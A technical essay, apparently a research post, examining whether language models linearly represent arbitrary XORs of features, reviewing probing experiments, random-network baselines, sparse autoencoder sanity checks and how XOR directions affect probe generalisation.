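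These results make it less surprising that a trained model contains some XORs, but they do not support RAX, because training rewards handling negation. Shah similarly suggested in the discussion of Marks's post that a model may often combine other features with "not" because negation changes what they imply. If so, even has_alice XOR has_not could be a by-product of a useful computation. The XOR of "true" and "banana" is harder to explain this way, and Marks considered it the clearer example of a useless XOR.

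### The reset network

To test whether XORs appear by chance in any large network, Marks made a reset network by shuffling the weights within each parameter of LLaMA-2-13B along its last dimension. This destroys what the model learned but preserves simple statistics of the weights, such as their sizes.

Marks reports that has_alice and has_not were still readable in the reset network, but the label was not. The first result is plausible because even a random network gives the word "Alice" the same embedding every time. The probe for has_alice XOR has_not was at most 75% accurate, so Marks rejected the idea that random high-dimensional structure produces the XORs.

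Marks tentatively preferred another explanation. A trained model computes many useful features, and some of them may happen to correlate more with "has_alice AND has_not" than with either part alone. A probe could add up these weak signals to get the AND, then use it to get the XOR. The reset network computes nothing useful, so if this explanation is right, a probe trained on it should fail to find the XOR.

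Commenters asked why some probes on the reset network scored well below 50%. The cause was the way Marks had split the data. Each statement is partnered with its negation, which names the same city and country. If Marks split the statements and the negations independently, 80% of the test statements had their partner in the training data.

This affects a probe that learns only which answer goes with each combination of city and country. If each combination occurs once among the statements and once among the negations, the probe gives the partner's answer for 80% of the test statements and is right half the time on the rest.

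| Target | Partner's answer | Test accuracy from memorising cities and countries |
|---|---|---|
| has_alice | same | 90% |
| has_not | opposite | 10% |
| label | opposite | 10% |
| has_alice XOR has_not | opposite | 10% |
| has_alice XOR label | opposite | 10% |
| has_not XOR label | same | 90% |

Real probes would memorise less perfectly, so their scores would be less extreme. Marks gave a similar explanation for the low scores, based on the countries the statements mention. If most of the training statements that mention India are true, most of the remaining ones that mention it must be false, because the full dataset is balanced.

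The flaw in the split cannot explain Marks's main result, because memorising would have lowered the accuracy for has_alice XOR has_not in the trained model, and the probe was almost always right. In the reset network, memorising could have hidden a weak XOR signal. It could also have made has_alice look readable when the probe was only recognising cities, unless the accuracy was above 90%. It could not have made has_not look readable, since it would have lowered that score.

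### The second run

Marks reran the test on 10,000 inputs without such partners. Each consisted of text generated by LLaMA-13B, then either the most likely next word or the hundredth most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". Marks mainly wanted to check that the scores far below 50% would go away with a larger dataset.

This run is a poor test of XOR in random networks because one of the single features was hard to read. After giving the reset network's results, Marks said the model had done badly on has_true, apparently meaning the reset network. Marks read the stream at the last word, which came right after "true" or "false". Information about an earlier word can reach the last position only through attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions. A trained model can learn to retrieve the previous word, but shuffled attention weights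 will usually mix it with everything else in the text. If a probe cannot read has_true, its failure to read has_true XOR has_banana is not evidence about whether random layers compute XORs.

The reset network has given no clean negative result. In the first run, has_not was readable, but the split leaves has_alice in doubt. The split was sound in the second run, but has_true was hard to read.

### Readable features can still be weak

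Even if has_alice and has_not were both perfectly readable in the reset network, the XOR might not be, because a random layer makes it from the product of the two signals. If has_alice shifts a neuron's weighted sum by u, has_not shifts it by v, and the sum has a spread of σ across inputs, the neuron's output contains about u/2 of has_alice and 0.40·uv/σ of the XOR. The XOR term is therefore 0.8·v/σ times as strong as the has_alice term, or 8% as strong if has_not shifts the sum by a tenth of its spread.

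A rough calculation shows how much this matters with Marks's amount of data. It assumes that has_alice shifts the activations by four standard deviations of the noise in either direction, and that the noise is equal and independent in all 5,120 dimensions. A simple probe that uses the difference between the two classes' average activations, estimated from 2,400 statements, would get has_alice right 99.99% of the time but the XOR only 53% of the time. Even with unlimited data, it would get the XOR right only 63% of the time.

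In the trained model, has_alice and has_not were among the strongest signals at the full stop. There was no reason to expect them to be as strong there in the shuffled model. So the two models may have differed mainly in how strongly they carried the single features, and accuracies near 100% would not reveal such a difference. Roger's random networks avoided this problem because their inputs were the features themselves, but those networks had no attention and did not process text.

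A commenter suggested that XORs come from interference between features. For example, if the attention heads that carry has_alice also carry has_not, each signal may change slightly when the other is present. This is another description of the XOR term, because

a·v_a + an·v_an = a·(v_a + n·v_an).

An XOR direction exists whenever the direction for has_alice depends on has_not. This interference could also occur in a random network, but a trained network that carries both features strongly to the same place would have more of it. So XORs in trained networks could still arise by accident, despite the reset network's failure.

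Another commenter argued that a random network is the wrong comparison. In their view, training favours representations from which a linear readout can solve many tasks, and XORs become readable as a side effect. The commenter predicted that XORs would be harder to read before layer 14. Marks's main experiment used only layer 14, so it could not test this prediction.

### Weaker results in other models

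One commenter tried to repeat the experiment on an unpublished model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews and the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "is positive". Probes for the single features exceeded 90%, but the XOR probe's score varied by layer and reached at most 75%. The commenter called this a low-confidence result.

An accuracy of 75% looks like the OR line, which needs no XOR term. However, the line reaches 75% only when both single features are perfectly readable. If the readouts of a and b have independent, bell-shaped errors, we get:

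| Accuracy for a and for b | Best linear readout without an XOR term | XOR of the two readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 100% and 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 95% and 95% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% and 90% | 63% | 82% |

An XOR accuracy of 75% would be evidence of a partial XOR signal if the single-feature accuracies were just above 90%, but not if they were close to 100%. Either way, it is lower than the near-perfect accuracy of Marks's probes. The last column is not a strict limit, since a network can represent an XOR more clearly than the features it combines, as the Othello network did with "mine or yours".

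Another group tested Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. A member of the group reported in the thread that the XOR probe exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer at training step 16,000. A public copy of Marks's code, *geometry of truth*, contains changes for tracking RAX through Pythia's training.

A single success among many combinations of layer and checkpoint is weak evidence. With a test set of 600 statements, as in Marks's first run, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Even if the OR line accounted for all of the accuracy, the best of several dozen such measurements could easily be near 79%. The Pythia result does suggest that near-perfect XORs are not a general property of language models, though a model this small may also represent the single features less strongly.

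### Does XOR need a quadratic probe?

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) seems to contradict Marks. It reports that reading an XOR from Pythia requires a probe of degree 2, which can multiply pairs of its inputs. A linear probe has degree 1. The result held at all six layers tested in each of two models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

Their inputs were short texts stating whether A, B and C were true or false. They trained one linear probe for each feature on the hidden state at the last word, and all three worked perfectly. They then fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 3 to the probes' scores and looked for the lowest degree at which the polynomial was almost always right. AND needed degree 1, the XOR of A and B needed degree 2, and the XOR of all three needed degree 3.

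The degree-1 model's only inputs in this test were therefore the scores for A, B and C. A linear combination of three nearly two-valued scores cannot give an XOR, just as a line across the square cannot. The hidden state had hundreds of other dimensions that might have contained the XOR, but the single-feature probes had already discarded them. The result is compatible with RAX being either true or false in Pythia.

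Lee and Kondor conclude that the required degree depends on the task, not on the network or layer. This is true for combining the scores of accurate single-feature probes, but not for a probe on the full activations. A nonlinear layer can lower the degree such a probe needs, as the neuron ReLU(3a + b) did for the XOR of a and b.

Their simulation has a similar limit. They embedded two −1/+1 features in 64 dimensions with a random linear map and a constant shift, then trained probes to predict whether the features were equal. A linear probe scored 50.1% and a quadratic one 100%. The map had no nonlinear step, so the four combinations of feature values, which start as the corners of a square, were only stretched and tilted in the 64 dimensions.

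In another test, linear probes saw the full hidden states. The task was to tell whether a subject and a verb agreed in number, which is again an XOR of two features, up to a negation. Lee and Kondor took the subject from one sentence and the verb from another, and joined their hidden states. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A model that multiplied two weighted sums of single-feature scores reached 0.90 to 0.96. Probes on the full hidden states, including a linear one, scored 0.20 to 0.32 lower.

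Pythia processed the two sentences separately, so neither hidden state could contain a product of the subject's number and the verb's number. A linear probe on the pair can only add a function of one sentence to a function of the other. The test shows what happens when a network could not have computed the XOR, but it doesn't show what Pythia does with two features of the same text.

### What a fair test needs

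A test of RAX should give the probe the full activations from a single text that contains both features, and the four combinations of the features should be equally common. Lee and Kondor's work on safety monitoring shows why balance matters. They defined a policy mismatch as the XOR of "the prompt is risky" and "the model refuses", and a linear combination of only the scores for those two features reached an AUROC of 0.91. With balanced combinations and equal noise in each, the AUROC would have been 0.5. A linear combination of two scores cannot multiply them, so the high figure must come from unequal combinations or from differences in how the scores vary.

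Another advantage of AUROC is that, on balanced data, any linear score from a and b alone ranks XOR-true cases above XOR-false ones exactly half the time, so the OR line has an AUROC of only 0.5. Experimenters who report accuracy should compare it with both 50% and 75%, and should lower the 75% if the single features are not perfectly readable. They can also centre the data, as Marks did, to remove one of the two features the line depends on.

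Related texts have to stay on the same side of the split. In Marks's data, this means keeping each statement with its negation, and it would be safer still to keep all statements about the same city together. A probe that only recognises cities would then score about 50% on every target instead of 10% or 90%.

A probe needs enough training examples for the number of dimensions, because with too few it can fit almost any labelling. Cover's theorem gives the share of all possible labellings of a set of points that a hyperplane can produce, provided that the points are in general position (have no special alignment). *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) uses the theorem to explain why a linear rule that fails on XOR in two dimensions can fit almost anything in thousands. In 5,120 dimensions, a probe with a threshold can fit every labelling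 of up to 5,121 points, and half of all labellings of 10,242 points. Marks trained on 2,400 statements, far fewer than 5,121. The second run had 8,000 training statements if Marks again used 80% for training, and a probe can fit nearly all labellings of that many points.

Probes therefore have to be judged on held-out texts, not on their training data. Marks tested on held-out texts, so overfitting doesn't explain the near-perfect XOR results. Low held-out accuracy is harder to interpret, because the probe may have had too few training examples. Training the same probe on 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 texts would help, since accuracy that is still rising at 50,000 suggests that the probe had too little data. Smaller models need fewer texts. Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions, so 2,400 texts are already more than twice the number at which a probe can fit half of all possible labellings.

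Papers should report single-feature accuracies with every XOR result, along with a measure of how strongly the activations vary with each feature. Otherwise, readers comparing a trained network with a random one could mistake a weak input signal for a missing XOR. Experimenters could also rescale the features in the random network to match their strength in the trained one.

RAX is a claim about arbitrary pairs of features, so a test needs many pairs chosen in advance. Marks tried only a few, and most involved individual words. One commenter predicted that prominent features, such as the presence of a word, would have readable XORs with many other features, while less prominent ones would not. Marks agreed that the next test should use features that a probe can clearly read but that do not depend on single words.

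A random control with freshly drawn weights shows what the architecture does before training. Shuffling the trained weights instead keeps their sizes, including any unusually large values, and shows whether those sizes alone are enough to make XORs readable.

The method of shuffling also matters. Each row of the embedding table is the vector for one word or word piece. "Permuting along the last dimension" could mean applying one permutation to every row, which would preserve all the learned distances between words, or permuting each row separately, which would destroy them. For a fair test, experimenters should specify which method they use and repeat both controls with several random draws, because a single shuffled network cannot show how much XOR accuracy varies by chance.

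## What training adds to the random starting point

A well-matched random control would show how many XORs the architecture produces by itself, but it would not explain the rest. Roger's random networks suggest that XORs are by-products of mixing, which training may leave in place. One commenter on Marks's post attributed them to interference between features that share neurons or attention heads. Marks tentatively preferred the explanation that models accumulate useful features that happen to correlate with "a AND b". Shah suggested that training favours computing many combinations because later layers can use them.

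These explanations lead to different predictions. Their proponents stated only a few of them, so most of the entries below are inferences. Pruning here means deleting the weights that matter least for predicting the next word.

| Explanation | Small models | Layers | XORs of three or more features | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-like mixing | weak, because a narrow stream has little room | from the first nonlinear layer that receives both features | fade quickly | all XORs weaken together |
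| Interference | above chance, because features share more neurons | wherever the same neurons or heads carry both features | weak, because three features must meet | XORs weaken as shared neurons go |
| Correlated useful features | weak, because there are fewer useful features | strongest where the model has most such features | weak, because few useful features track a triple | XORs last as long as the useful features |
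| Computation for later use | only the most useful pairs | strongest just before the layers that use them | present if useful | useful XORs survive |

The Pythia-70m result is largely inconclusive. By the earlier estimate, random mixing would let that model's residual stream hold the XORs of only about 22 balanced features, but if the single features are weak, their XORs would be hard to detect whatever their origin. Pruning would be more informative because it separates XORs that help the model from those that are only by-products.

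### A trained circuit for every AND

We can compare Newgas's toy network with a random layer neuron by neuron. The toy network receives 100 features coded 0/1, exactly three of them true, and has 1,000 ReLU neurons and a linear readout for each of the 4,950 pairs of features. Newgas trained its neurons and readouts to output the AND of every pair, with a small penalty on large weights. In most pairs both features are false, so Newgas weighted the loss to count pairs with zero, one and two true features equally.

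After training, each neuron's 100 input weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, arranged in no discernible pattern. Typically, the weight was 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron therefore took input from every feature and contributed to every AND. Newgas saw no sign of a separate neuron for each pair, even in layers with enough neurons for this.

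For any two features v₁ and v₂, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both features, B1 has it only on v₁, B2 has it only on v₂, and C has the negative weight on both. With the typical values, they make up about 56%, 19%, 19% and 6% of the layer. If we ignore the other features and set the bias to 0.05, the neurons' outputs are:

| Neurons | Both false | Only v₁ true | Only v₂ true | Both true |
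|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row, the AND, adds neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others, as the readout behind Theorem 3 does in a Gaussian layer. The other true feature adds noise, and averaging over each class reduces that noise.

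The outputs of the four classes are linearly independent, so some combination of them gives any truth table. These are the weights on the class averages:

| Target | A | B1 | B2 | C | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 4 | 2.67 | −4 | −2.67 | 13.3 |
| v₁ AND v₂ | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 16 |
| v₁ XOR v₂ | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | −13.33 | 26.7 |

(Newgas's printed formula for v₁ swaps B1 and B2, so it gives v₂.) The XOR readout needs twice the total weight of the single-feature readout, and half of that weight falls on class C, the smallest class, which has few neurons to average the noise over. If the noise is equal and independent in every neuron, the XOR readout has about 3.5 times the noise of the single-feature readout. For the Gaussian layer with two true features, the ratio was similar, about 3.7 (9.3 to 2.5).

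Training improves surprisingly little on a random first layer. Newgas found a similar pattern of readout weights with the first layer frozen at random values, and training that layer reduced the loss only by a constant factor. Training probably helps because a random Gaussian weight is sometimes close to zero, in which case the neuron gives the readout almost no information about that feature, whereas two-valued weights always contribute.

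When ten or more of the 100 features were true, training often failed to produce the circuit, particularly in layers with no more neurons than features. In some networks, training left the first layer at its random starting values and changed only the readout. Others computed about 0.4(v₁ + v₂), which involves no AND. Least squares gives 0.4 for a formula of this shape when the three cases (neither, one or both features true) count equally, because 0.4 minimises x² + (1 − 2x)².

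Newgas's network supports a mixture of the explanations. Training rewarded only AND, but XOR became readable too, so a model that learns one combination of two features may make the others readable as a side effect. XORs of features from unrelated tasks could become readable in the same way if the tasks share a layer of neurons like those in Newgas's network. The toy network does not test this, because its loss covered the AND of every pair of features. Its inputs are also much sparser than "Alice" and "not" were in Marks's data.

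### Learning one XOR among many inputs

Training has a much larger advantage when the task needs only one XOR. For n balanced features, a random layer needs on the order of n² neurons to make the XOR of any given pair readable. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) proves that a ReLU layer can learn the XOR of two of the n features when its width grows only as a power of log n. The proof covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts both layers after each small batch of examples.

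The pair term of a random neuron explains how this starts. Early in training the network's output is close to zero, and each step simply raises the average of the label times the output. If the label is −ab and a neuron has output weight c, the neuron's share of that average is −c times its pair coefficient, or about

−0.40·c·w_a·w_b/‖w‖.

If c is positive, raising this quantity pushes w_a towards −w_b and w_b towards −w_a, so the difference w_a − w_b grows and the sum w_a + w_b shrinks, each at a rate proportional to its current size. If c is negative, the sum grows instead. Gradient descent therefore amplifies the weak XOR term that a neuron already has by chance.

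Glasgow starts each output weight at the same size as the neuron's weight vector, which makes the growth rate about 0.40 per unit of training time (the number of steps times the step size). With n features, w_a and w_b each start at about 1/√n of the vector's length. They take about 5.8 units to grow by a factor of √n for 100 features and 8.6 for 1,000.

Glasgow calls this the signal-finding phase. In the next phase, the neurons that have learned a and b also acquire larger output weights, which makes their input weights grow faster. This feedback makes these neurons dominate the output, so only a small fraction of the neurons have to learn a and b early. In the ideal end point, the neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) have positive output weights, and ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b) have negative ones. Together they give |a − b| − |a + b|, which equals −2ab.

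Networks lose this advantage if their weights stay near the random start. They then learn much as a linear readout of fixed random features does, a situation known as the kernel regime. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, compare the guarantees for XOR. Leaving out constants and, for the examples, logarithmic factors, they are:

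| Training | Neurons | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regime | a power of n | n² | n² |
| ReLU, weights move far | a power of log n | a power of log n | n |
| Quadratic neurons, very large steps | a fixed number | log n | n |

With n = 1,000 features, n² is a million. The hidden constants and logarithms could change the comparison at any particular size, but the gap between n and n² grows with n.

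This kind of training makes one XOR readable but makes the others less so. As a neuron's weights align with a and b, its weights on the other features become relatively small, and its pair terms for those features become smaller still. A network trained on a narrow task could therefore contain fewer arbitrary XORs than before training.

### Keeping or merging the inputs

The size of the initial weights partly determines how much of the random layout remains after training. In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) trained a network with 20 layers of 500 neurons on the four XOR inputs and measured the distances between the inputs' activations in a hidden layer. With small initial weights, the activations for the two inputs whose XOR is true merged into one point, and those for the two whose XOR is false merged into another. With large initial weights, all four stayed apart.

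RAX fails in the merged network. The XOR can be read perfectly, but a and b cannot, because (1,0) and (0,1) have the same activations. If the activations for the four inputs do not lie in one plane, a linear readout can compute all 16 functions of a and b.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with a theory of two inputs whose activations start close together. Any change to the later layers then affects both outputs, so the fastest way to reduce the error is to move the activations closer if the target outputs agree and apart if they differ. With small initial weights, the squared distance between them ends up proportional to

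(distance between the inputs) × (distance between the target outputs),

which is zero when the targets agree. With large initial weights, the activations start far apart, and the later layers can fit each input without moving them.

A two-layer network with small initial weights merged only one of the pairs. If it had merged both and kept them apart from each other, each hidden neuron's output would depend only on the XOR, and at least one neuron would have to compute XOR by itself. A single neuron with an increasing activation function cannot do this, because thresholding its output divides the square along a straight line.

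Unused features can also disappear. In another experiment, each input combined a small image of a blob with a signal indicating whether to report the blob's horizontal or vertical position. Networks with small initial weights dropped the position that did not matter in the current context, while those with large initial weights kept both. When a network drops a feature, it also loses that feature's XORs with all other features. The probes of Xu and colleagues could not have detected this loss.

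These tasks are tiny, and the theory describes only two inputs at a time. When van Rossem and Saxe applied the theory to images of handwritten digits, the predicted and measured distances correlated at 0.70, or 0.51 without pairs of the same digit. The results make it plausible that useless XORs survive in networks that stay close to their random starting point, but they do not show how close language models stay to theirs.

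### Random baselines for learned features

Researchers who look for features without choosing them in advance often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. Each latent adds one direction to the reconstruction, and researchers treat the latents as candidates for the model's features. As with XOR probes, a good score means little unless it is better than the score from a random baseline.

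Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the weights with Gaussian noise matching each weight matrix's mean and variance. Another version was Pythia before any training. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so the vector did not identify the word.

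They then had a language model describe what activates each latent and try to pick out the activating words from that description alone. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the negative control were near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations also tended to be closer between trained and randomised models than between either and the control.

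Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models with a simple measure of variety, the entropy of each latent's activity across different words. It is zero if the latent responds to a single word and rises as its activity spreads over more. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. For example, one latent in the untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant people, shoes or training devices, while a latent in the trained model responded to several words about economic development. Latents that were both varied and easy to describe appeared only with the trained model.

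So the random transformers mostly passed on the identity of single words. This fits the behaviour of a random ReLU neuron with 100 input features, where each single feature accounts for about 150 times as much variance as each pair term. Using a latent for an XOR that weak would do little to reduce the reconstruction error that an autoencoder is trained to minimise.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead and used a fully trained language model, Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder contains the latents' directions. They froze one or the other at random values. In a softer version, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. In their headline comparison, the random baseline scored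 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing with a single latent and 0.73 for editing the model's answers, while the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72.

The individual results show larger gaps. They come from two types of autoencoder and slightly different sparsity settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
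|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The softer baseline is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned feature at right angles to that start. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Near-equal scores for this baseline therefore do not show that learned directions are unnecessary. When the random parts are fully frozen, learned and random autoencoders differ in reconstruction and editing. Single-latent probing is the only test on which they barely differ.

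*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports another baseline for probing, in which individual coordinates of the residual stream in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B reached 0.65 without an autoencoder. All the paper's autoencoders did significantly better, but a frozen random decoder can also reach 0.70. Having tens of thousands of latents to choose from raises the score even if training never aligned their directions with anything.

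The absence of an XOR latent is equally weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of which were among the most common. An autoencoder could easily miss a weak XOR that a supervised probe would find.

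### Training only the way in and out

Random transformers can do more than pass on single words if training chooses their inputs. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the internal layers of two-layer transformers at random values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn words and positions into vectors, and the final linear readout. With 1,024 dimensions, these models reached 100% on all four algorithmic tasks. Training just the readout, which is close to putting a linear probe on a random network, gave much worse results:

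| Task | Embeddings and readout trained | Only the readout trained |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding the value that goes with a marker | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 92.3% |

The first task is a larger version of XOR, which is addition modulo 2. When two numbers can each take 199 values, they have 198² = 39,204 independent interaction terms. A readout from 1,024 dimensions can capture at most 2.6% of each term on average, which is why the readout failed. Training the embeddings placed the numbers on circles in a few dimensions. The random layers then had far fewer directions to multiply together, and the products that the task needed fit into the available dimensions.

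The trick needs width. With only 16 dimensions, the random transformer got 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained one got 97.2%.

Training the internal layers also increases how much a network can memorise. Zhong and Andreas tested how well models with 128 dimensions could memorise a random number for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. The fully trained model recalled 80.5% of them, while the model with random internal layers recalled 4.5%. Part of the difference comes from the number of trainable weights, but the fully trained model also stored more per trainable weight (2.9 bits compared with 0.4). Random layers compute generic products of their inputs, which no choice of embeddings can turn into an efficient store of arbitrary facts. On simple children's stories, random transformers produced grammatical but largely nonsensical text.

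### From readable to used

None of these baselines shows whether a language model uses its XORs. To test that, an experimenter has to change the XOR inside the model and see whether the output changes.

In RAVEL, the editing test in the autoencoder comparisons, Karvonen and colleagues transfer selected latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Two other tests in SAEBench set latents to zero and measure how a probe's accuracy changes. They show how cleanly the latents isolate a concept, but not whether the model uses that concept, because the model's later layers never run.

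The same approach would work for has_alice XOR has_not. If a and n are the two features coded as −1 or +1, their XOR contributes the term an·v_an to the average activation. To estimate v_an, an experimenter can take the average activation for each of the four combinations, add the two where a and n agree, subtract the two where they differ, and divide by four. Subtracting 2an·v_an from an activation then flips the XOR without changing the components for a and n. The probe's weights give a poorer estimate of v_an because they also compensate for noise and other features.

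Any change to the stream can disturb the output, so the experimenter should compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. Flipping has_not XOR label would be a useful positive control, since the model needs that XOR to judge negated statements and flipping it should change those judgements. If the control works and flipping has_alice XOR has_not has no more effect than a random change, the model probably doesn't use has_alice XOR has_not, even though it can be read from the stream.

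However, the flipped activation is unnatural, because in real text a and n determine their XOR. The contradiction might change the model's output even if the model doesn't normally use the XOR. Another test is to remove the v_an component from the activations on ordinary text and measure how much next-word prediction worsens. This avoids an outright contradiction, but it can miss an XOR that later layers recompute from a and n.

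The commenter who proposed interference suggested deleting the neurons or attention heads that carry *a* and probing for the XOR again. If the XOR comes from shared components, it should disappear with them. But deleting too much would also remove an XOR that the model computes for a purpose, and deleting too little would leave enough of *a* for the XOR to remain readable. So the test is convincing only if a probe can no longer read *a* but can still read the XOR, which would show that the model stores the XOR separately.

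## What XOR directions do to linear probes

An XOR that the model never uses can still mislead a probe. In the January 2024 post, Marks argued that if RAX holds, linear probes should fail when the test data differ from the training data in even one feature. Probes often do better than that, so either RAX is false or most XOR directions are too weak to affect probes much.

### Training while b stays constant

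Suppose we train a linear probe to detect a, "the statement is true", using only texts about geography. Let b be the feature "the text is about geography". If both features are coded as −1 or +1, the product ab encodes their XOR. Since b is +1 on every training text, ab always equals a, so the training data can't distinguish the two and the probe learns a mixture of their directions. On texts about other subjects, b is −1 and ab equals −a, so the XOR part of the mixture pushes the probe's output towards the wrong answer.

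To work out the damage, write the average activation as

a·v_a + b·v_b + ab·v_ab,

and suppose the three directions are perpendicular, with α the length of v_a and β the length of v_ab. A difference-of-means probe takes as its weights the average activation of the true cases minus that of the false ones. With b fixed at +1, these weights point along v_a + v_ab. The average score is then proportional to a(α² + β²) in training and to a(α² − β²) after b flips.

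If β = α, the score after the flip averages zero for true and false cases alike, and the probe guesses. If β = α/3, the margin only falls from 1.11α² to 0.89α², a loss of 20%. With equal noise in every direction, we can turn these margins into accuracies:

| β/α | Share of the margin left after b flips | Accuracy after the flip, if it was 99% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 99% | 98.9% |
| 1/3 | 80% | 97% |
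| 0.6 | 47% | 86% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | −60% | 8% |

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) simulated two of these cases. In one model, neurons responded with random strengths, equal on average, to a colour, a shape and their XOR. Decoders could read all three, but a decoder trained under one condition was at chance under another, as when β = α. In the other model, neurons responded strongly only to the XOR, and decoders for colour and shape fell below chance. As two monkeys learned an XOR rule, their recorded neural activity moved from the first pattern towards the second.

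### How strong the XORs are in a random layer

In a random ReLU neuron without a bias, the coefficient of a is w_a/2 and that of ab is about 0.40·w_a·w_b/‖w‖. Squaring both and averaging over the layer gives

β²/α² ≈ 0.16/(0.25n) = 0.64/n,

because w_b² is on average 1/n of ‖w‖². With 100 features, β is about 0.08α and the probe loses 1.3% of its margin. Even with two features, where the exact ratio is 0.36, it keeps almost half. Marks had wondered whether a model might record which features are basic and make them more salient than their XORs. A random layer does this with no record of anything, simply because each feature has to share its pair terms with all the others.

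This calculation assumes that the other 98 features vary in the training data. If they are constant too, the probe cannot distinguish a from its products with all of them, and the effects of these small terms add up. A neuron's response to a depends on whether the other features activate it, so a probe trained with those features fixed puts nearly all its weight on the neurons active in that setting. If every other feature then flips, almost all of these neurons turn off and the margin drops to about zero.

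More generally, if a fraction f of the other features flips, the share of the margin left is about 1 − arccos(1 − 2f)/π, with the angle in radians. That is 94% when 1% of them flip, 80% when 10% flip and 50% when half flip. This estimate requires a layer much wider than the number of features, and a skip connection would reduce the loss. So a random layer gives little reason to worry, as Marks does, about a single changed feature, but more reason to worry about very uniform training data.

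Probes on random image encoders also transfer poorly. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes to read the positions of people and animals from scenes drawn in one style, then tested them on another style. With a trained encoder, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. With the same encoder at random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, and the cross-style correlation for animals was zero or negative. The test did not isolate XOR terms, so other effects of the change in style may explain part of the loss.

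### Probes that lean on faint directions

A faint XOR direction is harmless to a difference-of-means probe, but other probes can amplify it. Linear discriminant analysis divides each direction's signal by its noise variance. If the noise has standard deviation σ_a along v_a and σ_ab along v_ab, the margins become

α²/σ_a² + β²/σ_ab² in training and α²/σ_a² − β²/σ_ab² after b flips.

An XOR direction ten times fainter than a, but with a tenth of the noise, therefore brings the probe down to chance.

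Logistic regression can also put weight on the XOR. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that on separable data, without a penalty on large weights, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin. If some unrelated feature overlaps with v_a, this boundary tilts away from v_a to avoid the interference, and the tilt can shift weight onto the XOR. A strong penalty on squared weights pulls the probe back towards the difference of means. Newgas likewise expects regularisation to favour the plain feature, because an XOR readout needs larger weights. But no penalty removes the mixture entirely, because a and ab remain identical in the training data.

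### Transfer in language models

Marks's truth probes generalised well from statements beginning "Alice:" to statements beginning "Bob:", even though has_alice XOR label was also readable. The margin formula implies that this XOR was weaker than the label itself. has_alice XOR has_not appears only from about the sixth principal component on, which is consistent with this but involves a different pair of features.

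Probes transferred worse from affirmative to negated statements. Here b is has_not, and the model needs the XOR to classify negated statements as true or false. The general and polarity-dependent truth directions in *Truth is Universal* correspond to v_a and v_ab, so a probe trained on affirmative statements learns their sum.

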